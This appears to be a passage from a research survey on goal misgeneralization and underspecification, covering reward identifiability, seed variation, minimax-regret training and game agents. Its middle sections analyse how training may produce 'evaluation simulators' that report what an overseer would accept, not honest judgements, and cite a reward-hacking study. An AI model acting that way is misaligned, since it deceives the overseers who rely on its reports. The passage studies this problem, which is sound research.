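Much of the uncertainty in Bellot and colleagues' bounds comes from not knowing what the agent believes about the world. But even an agent with a perfect model of the world can be unpredictable, because training may not fully determine its goal.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

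Developers who cannot write a suitable reward function by hand can try to infer one from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of trajectories (sequences of transitions). In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine about the reward function. They follow Manski in describing the ambiguity instead of adding assumptions to remove it. For each kind of data, they list the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged.

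One such change, potential shaping, adds this amount to the reward for each transition:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in room M and 0 everywhere else. An agent that enters the room gains an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. On the next step it leaves and loses 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. The added terms cancel like this along every trajectory and leave only −Φ(starting state), which the agent cannot influence. Potential shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount rate, whichever states the actions lead to.

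Other changes to the reward function preserve optimal policies only under the transition probabilities of the training environment. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability in training, and earns nothing either way. A second reward function gives +100 for reaching X and −100 for reaching Y. The action's average reward is still zero, so the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states. If the probability of reaching X rises to 51% in deployment, the action is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 points on average. With rewards of ±10,000, it would be worth 200.

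Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, however slightly, then for any average reward one chooses, some reward function matches the true one in training and gives the action that average reward in deployment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and limits how much one can lose by optimising the wrong one. After any change in the transition probabilities, or almost any change in the discount rate, the standard kinds of demonstration are compatible with reward functions at the maximum distance of 1. In the example with room M, an agent with a discount rate of 0.95 would gain 9 points on entering and lose the equivalent of 9.5 on leaving, so it would have a reason to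 avoid the room.

These results allow rewards of any size and require the reward to depend on the next state. If every reward had to be between 0 and 1, two reward functions that gave the action the same average at 50% could differ by at most 0.02 at 51%. A credible limit on the size of rewards would therefore make small changes much less worrying, at least for a single step. It would help less with transitions that never happened in training.

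### A transition that never occurs in training

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall. It can take a corridor to the depot, which earns 1 point and ends the task, or try a door. The door is always locked in training, so trying it leaves the robot in the hall with no reward. In deployment someone has unlocked the door, which leads to a laboratory where the task also ends.

| Reward function | Reaching the depot | Trying the locked door | Entering the laboratory | Best choice in deployment |
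|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −10 | Corridor |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | Door |

In the training environment, the transition into the laboratory has probability zero. Each policy therefore has the same expected return under A as under B, and more training episodes would not help to separate them. If A is right but the robot pursues B, it loses 11 points by going through the door. A reward function that assigns −1,000 to entering the laboratory fits the training data equally well, and if that one is right, the robot loses 1,001 points.

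Demonstrations and comparisons of whole trajectories do not constrain the reward for transitions that the robot cannot reach from its starting point. Comparisons of trajectory fragments can constrain more, because the fragments can begin anywhere. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of fragments, with a known pattern of human error, determine the reward for every transition that is possible in the training environment. Entering the laboratory is impossible there, so its reward remains unconstrained. Data from a second environment in which the door opens could constrain it, and they suggest combining environments for this reason. They conclude that if the states an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

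### Honest answers and simulated evaluations

Friedl and colleagues apply similar reasoning to systems that answer questions. They study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the correct value. If a system is capable enough and its information settles the question, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Developers might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding correct answers.

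In one example, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training code and gets every label right. An honest answerer, which reports its own best judgement, would earn full reward in training. So would an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would answer. In deployment, some of the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the two can give different answers.

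Suppose 5% of deployment code contains one of these subtle bugs, and the agent can detect all of them. The honest answerer is then right every time and the evaluation simulator is right 95% of the time. But the simulator is wrong about every subtle bug, and those are the bugs the engineer most needs help with.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution that training uses. An unintended goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, under some distribution, every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very badly by the intended one. (They do not put a number on "very badly".)

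Their Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may return any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, this strategy may return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so the strategy may return it. It then performs very badly on the intended goal under the distribution where the two goals diverge.

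Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to an evaluator that is always right in training but makes mistakes under some other distribution. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in training, it may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion, but only for evaluators that already make predictable mistakes in training. Suppose the agent can recognise a kind of bug that the engineer misses 70% of the time. Calling the code correct then earns a reward 70% of the time, and reporting the bug only 30%. An agent that maximises reward must call the code correct, so every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer missed only 30% of these bugs, reporting them would earn more.

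This theorem depends on exact optimisation. If bugs of that kind appear in 1% of the training code, reporting them honestly lowers the average reward by 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.4 percentage points, so a procedure that accepts any agent scoring within 1% of the best could still return an honest one.

### Is training indifferent between goals?

Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 prove only that training "may" return the wrong agent. They give no probability, so the chance could be 99% or one in a million. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This claim omits the premise of indifference. A strategy whose inductive bias always led to the honest answerer would be a counterexample.

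Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may return either. Even a procedure that always returned the honest answerer would count as indifferent until the developers had grounds to rule out the simulator. So the theorem is a sound warning about what developers can claim, but weak evidence about what training will produce.

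Indifference is unrealistic as a literal description of training algorithms. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and the other 96 on one goal followed by another. During training, the agents saw only one object at a time. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

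The training reward did not constrain these choices, but each agent's choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This consistency alone would not show a bias, because each run could have settled on its own preferences by chance, but there were also patterns across agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference for features of the first goal persisted after training on the second. When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals.

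A bias may favour the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every multiple-choice question in a biased training set was option A. The reward was correct for every question, yet the language model learned to choose answers by their position.

Neither experiment compares honest answerers with evaluation simulators. Honesty might be easier to learn, because a simulator has to model the engineer as well as the code, but a language model has already been trained extensively to predict what people would write. Without evidence about the particular training procedure, a developer should assume that training could produce either agent. Evidence of a bias towards honesty could justify a stronger claim, but Brown and Young's results suggest that an extra stage of training might change that bias.

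### Limiting the worst-case loss

Developers can also change the training objective to separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training may allow an agent to pursue the proxy goal if the situations that separate it from the intended goal are rare enough. They call each situation, such as a maze layout, a "level", and the situations that separate the goals "distinguishing levels".

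Suppose the levels that distinguish two goals make up 0.1% of training, and an agent passes if its average loss is at most 1%. An agent with the maximum loss of 1 on those levels and no loss elsewhere has an average loss of 0.001 × 1 = 0.1%, so it passes.

A limit on the worst-case loss rejects the same agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn the minimax regret rule into a training objective, with regret measured in expected reward. Training then looks for the policy π that achieves

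min over π of [max over mixes of levels of the expected regret of π]

The worst mix of levels for the proxy agent consists entirely of distinguishing levels. If it gets no reward in levels where full reward was possible, its regret is 100%. The tolerance is 1%, so any larger loss in a distinguishing level would be enough to reject it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret. An accepted policy then has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average. They also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best possible reward under every mix must satisfy this objective.

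The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, so that every policy loses at least 50% on average in the worst mix of the two. The objective then allows losses of up to 50% plus ε in other levels, even those where the agent could have avoided any loss.

Training should also limit regret instead of maximising the worst-case reward. If one maze has no path to the goal, every policy scores zero there, so all policies have the same worst-case reward. Every policy has zero regret in that maze, because none could have done better.

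### Results in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training, which uses a fixed mix of levels, needed to produce the intended behaviour.

| Intended goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
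|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner in the first game and one that spent too long collecting keys in the third. In the second game, the researchers deliberately made the proxy goal easier to learn by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. These thresholds therefore depend on the design of the game and the network, and do not show how common distinguishing cases must be for other systems.

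The regret-based methods start from the same mix of levels but use an adversary, a part of the training program that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. A simpler adversary stores these levels and replays them, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour if distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, and some did so at lower shares.

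ACCEL did best when the researchers calculated the highest possible reward in each level exactly. It was then robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one level in 100,000. Such calculations are rarely possible outside simple games, so a more practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely happened to achieve a high reward in distinguishing levels, so the program underestimated its regret there and did not select those levels often enough. The theorem assumes an adversary that finds the worst mix of levels. The bound loosens only slightly if the adversary is slightly imperfect, but this one was far from finding the worst mix.

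### Only levels the designer can generate

The designer does not need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing, but the training program must be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the adversary could not find any if the original mix contained none. When ACCEL used edits that could create distinguishing levels, it sometimes prevented goal misgeneralization even if the original mix had none.

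The theorem's guarantee for every possible mix of levels therefore covers only levels that the program can generate. Minimax regret can bring some off-support situations into training, but it cannot separate goals that agree in all of those levels. For the delivery robot, the designer would have to simulate an unlocked door and set the reward for entering the laboratory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably reflects the intended goal in levels that distinguish the goals, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

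That assumption fails when the evaluator's own judgement is wrong. A designer who deliberately puts subtle bugs into working code knows the correct labels without spotting the bugs, and can use them to train against evaluation simulators. For bugs that nobody has recognised, the reward still comes from the engineer, who marks the honest answer wrong. On that code, the honest answerer's regret is 100%, as measured by the training reward, and the evaluation simulator's is zero. An adversary that could generate such code would select it for its high regret, and so train the agent to simulate the engineer.

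## Retraining the same model many times

The theorems in the last section prove that functions can fit the training data equally well and still differ elsewhere, but they don't show which of these functions training produces. Researchers can partly answer that by running the same training procedure many times. They fix the data, the network's design and the main settings, and vary only choices that should not matter, usually the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. After checking that the resulting models have about the same held-out score, they run stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary held-out data do not show.

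D'Amour and colleagues applied this design to several practical systems in 2020. Some stress tests compared groups within the ordinary data, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data from a new source or changed each input in a specific way. In each case they asked whether the models differed more on the stress test than on held-out data, and whether held-out scores predicted which models would do well on the stress test.

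### The case studies of 2020

The table gives the clearest results. All these models are far smaller than current ones.

| System | Runs | Ordinary held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% right (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated images: 19.7% right (2.4 points) |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 | 86.2% right (0.1 points) | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% right (1.9 points) |
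| BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of jobs: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| BERT, working out what a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation with the gender balance of jobs: 0.26 to 0.51 |

For the vision models, held-out accuracy did not noticeably predict accuracy on the altered images. Models with similar scores could also behave differently. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in varied positions and settings, the 50 ResNets averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet two of them picked at random gave different answers on 51% of the pictures, compared with about 25% on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

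BERT is a language model that first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it from five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. To test for gender stereotypes, they had each model rate how similar a sentence about someone in a given profession was to the same sentence about a man or a woman. They checked whether these ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was strong in some models and weak in others, and its strength had little relation to a model's held-out score. Models from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble each other, so the pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed.

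One study fine-tuned a model that detects diabetic eye disease ten times and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between the models on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera.

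Another medical model used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three types of network unit. On a scale where higher is better, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on ordinary data. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and varied more. These changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seeds, and the two versions' reversals were mostly at different points in the patients' records.

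The arbitrary choice can be which inputs a model uses, instead of its seed. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from different choices among such variants. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best model on British data would have done little to find a good one for the non-British group.

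### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen found the widest spread, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

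The stress test included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first does not imply the second, but a model that relies on shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0%, where the model made this mistake every time, to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Scores were fairly stable across retrained models on five of the stress test's six main categories. The exception was the swaps, which require only the most basic grammar, and a developer could not have told from the ordinary scores that the models differed on them. McCoy and colleagues may also have understated the spread, because they started every run from the same pretrained BERT, and D'Amour and colleagues later found that the pretraining seed has an effect too.

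Such sentences are probably rare in the training data rather than impossible. The experiment is therefore also evidence that a real training procedure can leave a model's behaviour on rare inputs undetermined, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis of small tolerances would suggest.

### Seeds in more recent language models

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so few researchers have done it repeatedly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely consistent between runs of the same model size. The only two outliers were runs of the largest model, and both had sudden jumps in training error.

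Individual answers were less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions where the models did better than guessing, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally common answers, two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. These were ordinary benchmarks, so the result does not show how far the models would diverge under a stress test. Gender-bias scores also varied between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable benchmarks caused the variation.

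*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to each next token (a word or part of a word). The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Scale may therefore reduce the spread, but unevenly, since predictions for rare tokens converged less reliably than those for common ones. Rare tokens are still within the training support, and agreement could be weaker outside it.

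Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it on larger models, though *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are still rare. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model on the same data five times, then measured how harmful its responses were. Harmfulness rose in every case, but how much depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. From a single run, a developer could have predicted that other runs would also increase harmfulness, but not by how much.

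Seed effects can also be larger than the error bars researchers usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the fine-tuning seed. The variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark, which is about 3.4 percentage points. Comparing two training methods with one run each could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better.

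### Noise in the test

Some of the spread between runs comes from the test set itself. If a hundred equally good models take a short test, their scores will differ because each makes different mistakes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separates this noise from real differences in quality. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If errors on different examples are independent across runs, the variance of the error rate on n examples should be

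(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance above this amount, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an estimate of how much the models' true error rates differ.

Jordan trained 60,000 networks to classify small images. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the formula predicted 0.145 from noise alone. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was about 0.033 points, so choosing the seed with the best test score would have barely improved accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

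True accuracy varied more between runs when the inputs differed from the training data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, Jordan estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary distribution and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The variation on sketches is real but small. Among 50 runs, the best and worst would be expected to differ by more than a percentage point on sketches.

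When a retrained model's accuracy varies more within a small group than overall, the extra variation may be noise. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a classifier of skin conditions ten times, and its accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels at random and found that noise could explain most of the extra variation. Only one skin type showed a difference that chance would rarely produce, and they treat that result as exploratory.

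### Underspecification or structural conflict?

D'Amour and colleagues use the spread among the retrained models to rule out a structural conflict like the one behind the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on ink marks. If some models have a defect and others with equal held-out scores do not, a model can reach the best held-out score without the defect.

A failure that every run shares is harder to diagnose. The ResNets lost about 56 percentage points on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between runs, so most of the loss was shared. A structural conflict could cause this, but so could an inductive bias that leads every run to the same poor solution when better ones fit equally well.

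A developer can distinguish these explanations by removing the suspect cue and retraining. If the held-out score falls, the cue may have carried information that the model needed. If the score stays the same, an equally good model without the cue exists. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day. It did just as well on ordinary data, so the model had not needed the time of day to perform well there.

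Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found the same freedom in models that predict whether prostate-cancer patients will survive for ten years. They surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, such as cancer stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival, with everything else equal. They trained one model with these constraints and one without. Both had an AUC of 0.77, so each ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. But the unconstrained model sometimes predicted a higher chance of survival as the cancer stage rose.

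More data did not remove the difference. Vallon and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, but with larger samples the two performed about equally well. The gap between their predictions shrank at first, then levelled off. The two kinds of model still behaved differently when trained on all 68,345 available patients.

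This comparison changed an assumption instead of the random seed, so it found models that retraining without constraints might never produce. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' views lowered accuracy, so the data ruled out some alternatives. The study does not show that the constrained model would do better at a new hospital, but a developer could adopt it without losing accuracy on the existing test.

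### What a spread proves

McCoy and colleagues' BERT models scored about 84% on ordinary data, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A score of about 84% on ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained this way will get at least half of the swaps right. Apart from sampling error, a sound bound for the next run has to include everything from 0.0% to 66.2%, about two thirds of the 0% to 100% range that would apply without any assumptions. The experiment doesn't establish whether another run could score above 66.2%.

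One can test a finished model directly on the swaps. The spread across training runs matters for predicting how a retrained or updated version will behave. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one particular trained model, not its architecture or learning algorithm.

A small spread is much weaker evidence. If 100 runs all behave alike on a test, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the chance that another run of the same procedure will behave differently. This is useful to a developer who will never change the procedure, but it does not limit how many other functions fit the data. The runs share one inductive bias, so all 100 may learn the colour rule even when the shape rule also fits. D'Amour and colleagues expect varying other routine choices, such as the optimisation method or the learning rate, to reveal many more models with equal scores.

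The runs may also differ in ways that the chosen test does not measure. In the BERT experiments, a model's performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network with random, fixed weights in its first layer. For each choice of these weights, they could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled that model's error but barely affected another model with the same error on ordinary inputs.

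### Training models to disagree

Instead of waiting for a seed to produce a different function, researchers can make disagreement part of the training objective. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models at once and penalise them for relying on the same features. They use each model's input gradient, a list of how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

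cos²(angle between g₁ and g₂)

This is 1 if the models respond to the same changes and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. A second penalty discourages models from responding to changes that natural images rarely contain. Without it, models could keep the first penalty low by each relying on a different small set of pixels.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. At test time, only one picture in each collage matched the label. Ordinary training produced models that relied on the handwritten digit. They scored 99.8% when the digit was informative, but only 50% when the house number or the vehicle was. With the penalties and some fine-tuning, a set of eight models included one that scored 99.7% on digits, one that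 scored 90.9% on house numbers, one that scored 81.4% on clothing and one that scored 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of models trained directly on each task.

Teney and colleagues' experiment with medical images shows more directly why a small spread can mislead. The task was to recognise tumours in tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data. They took the internal features of an existing network and retrained only a linear classifier on top. Across seeds, its accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When they penalised similarity between classifiers, the same features yielded some that were more accurate and some that were less, and the best in each run averaged 81.6%. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not predict which classifiers would do well at the new ones. Ordinary retraining had produced nearly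 the same classifier every time, although the features allowed much more varied ones.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, measure disagreement on unlabelled deployment inputs. They train one network with several heads, or output layers, that must all fit the labelled training data. Each pair of heads also has to make its predictions as close to statistically independent as possible on the unlabelled inputs. For heads i and j, the quantity to minimise is their mutual information:

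I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum covers every pair of answers a and b, and p(a, b) is how often the heads give those answers together. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head can disagree completely with another by always giving the opposite answer, while still relying on the same features.

The colour-and-shape case shows how this differs from counting disagreements. Suppose that 20% of deployment objects are mismatched, as before, and that the matched ones are evenly split between red round and blue square. Colour and shape disagree on 20% of objects, and so do AND and OR, but the mutual information is about 0.28 bits for the first pair and 0.42 bits for the second. The method would favour colour and shape because they are the least dependent pair among the four rules.

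But the heads could lower this value below 0.28 by disagreeing on matched objects in the deployment data, where all four rules agree. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) identify this weakness in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Lee and colleagues' method works best when the competing concepts are independent in deployment, which typically means they disagree on half of the inputs. A similar method from *Agree to Disagree* works best when the concepts disagree on every input.

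ACE requires only a lower limit on how often the concepts disagree. It finds the unlabelled inputs on which two heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those inputs. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images and text. When the concepts disagreed on 10% of inputs, ACE did best with a limit of 10%. It did poorly with a limit of 50% when the true rate was lower. In the colour-and-shape case, a limit of 10% would be safe, while 50% would force the heads to disagree about ordinary objects. The search therefore depends on an assumption about how often the concepts will disagree in deployment, and failing to find a rival function does not prove that none exists.

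### Choosing with a few labels

To choose between heads that disagree, Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the inputs where the heads' predictions differ most, then keep the head that predicts those labels most accurately. In their example, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a head may have learned to recognise either the animal or the background. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to tell which.

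In the colour-and-shape example, labelling a red square halves the set of indistinguishable functions, because the colour and OR rules give it 1 while the shape and AND rules give it 0. If the designer wants the colour rule, the labels narrow the possibilities as follows.

| Labels available | Rules that still fit | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Matched objects only | Colour, shape, AND, OR | 80% to 100% |
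| Also: a red square is 1 | Colour, OR | 90% to 100% |
| Also: a blue round object is 0 | Colour | 100% |

Labelling deployment objects at random would also work, but it would take 15 labels on average to see both kinds of mismatched object. With k binary labels, one can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, so 20 labels could single out one rule among a million if each input split the remaining rules in half.

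Lee and colleagues typically used 16 labels to choose between two heads. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, their method did better with four deployment labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. But the labels must be correct. The engineer who misses subtle bugs would choose the evaluation simulator over the honest answerer.

The intended rule must also be among those the heads have learned. If they have learned only the AND and OR rules, the label for the red square selects OR, which is still wrong about blue round objects. The second label, for a blue round object, would contradict OR too and show that neither head had learned the intended rule.

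## Game-playing agents tested after the goal was moved

An agent that has learned the wrong rule can act on it over many steps, whereas a classifier only gives answers. Researchers often study such agents in games whose levels are generated by a program, which lets them know exactly what training covered and put the goal where it never appeared in training.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.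 Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper is a later version of this work with more experiments.

### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin in *CoinRun* may still run into it, so getting the coin often does not show that the agent has even partly learned the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins, while a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain it. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

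Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent reaches it by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, the average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. An agent can't steer towards a coin it can't see, so the rewards it earned with a visible coin were probably accidental too.

"Go right" could also mean either moving right or reaching the end wall, since both lead to the coin in ordinary levels. The agent's network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before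 the wall. The actor's choices therefore fit the goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall.

### What the training levels leave open

If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, levels with the coin elsewhere are outside the training support. The training data are consistent with any success rate from 0 to 1 on those levels. For example, an agent that avoided every coin except those beside the end wall would lose no reward in training but would almost always fail when the coin was placed elsewhere.

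Information about the new levels can help an agent get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and used a proprietary algorithm (also called ACE) to produce two candidate reward functions. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the first, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. An agent trained on the average of the two, without that choice, got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

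Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. Even 2% cut the share of levels in which the agent ran past the coin to roughly a third. When the coin can appear anywhere during training, levels with a moved coin are within the training support. Unlimited training data would then identify which behaviour earns reward at every position, so the remaining questions are whether the sample contains enough of these levels and whether the training procedure learns from them.

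A training procedure that tolerates small losses may not learn from a few levels with moved coins. Suppose an agent that always goes right gets 59% of moved coins and all the others. If 2% of training levels have moved coins, it misses only 0.02 × 41%, or about 0.8%, of all coins. But the developer can measure this failure by generating more levels with moved coins, subject to the usual sampling limits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues address the weakness by training against the worst mix of levels.

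Shah and colleagues tried a narrower change, placing training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. The agents then did well with coins anywhere in the level. This differs from the earlier remedy because coins in the other 80% of the level were still off-support. The training data were consistent with any success rate there, so the right behaviour came only from the procedure's inductive bias. Even if all ten agents succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another run would fail is about 26%.

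### Corners, keys and shields

Koch and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze game, where they trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They suggest that training favoured going to the corner, like "go right" in CoinRun, because the actions it requires are simple.

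*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) also found that maze agents always learned to seek a location rather than an object, regardless of the training method. The paper's explanations are conjectures, for example that location may be simpler to learn or more prominent in the agent's input.

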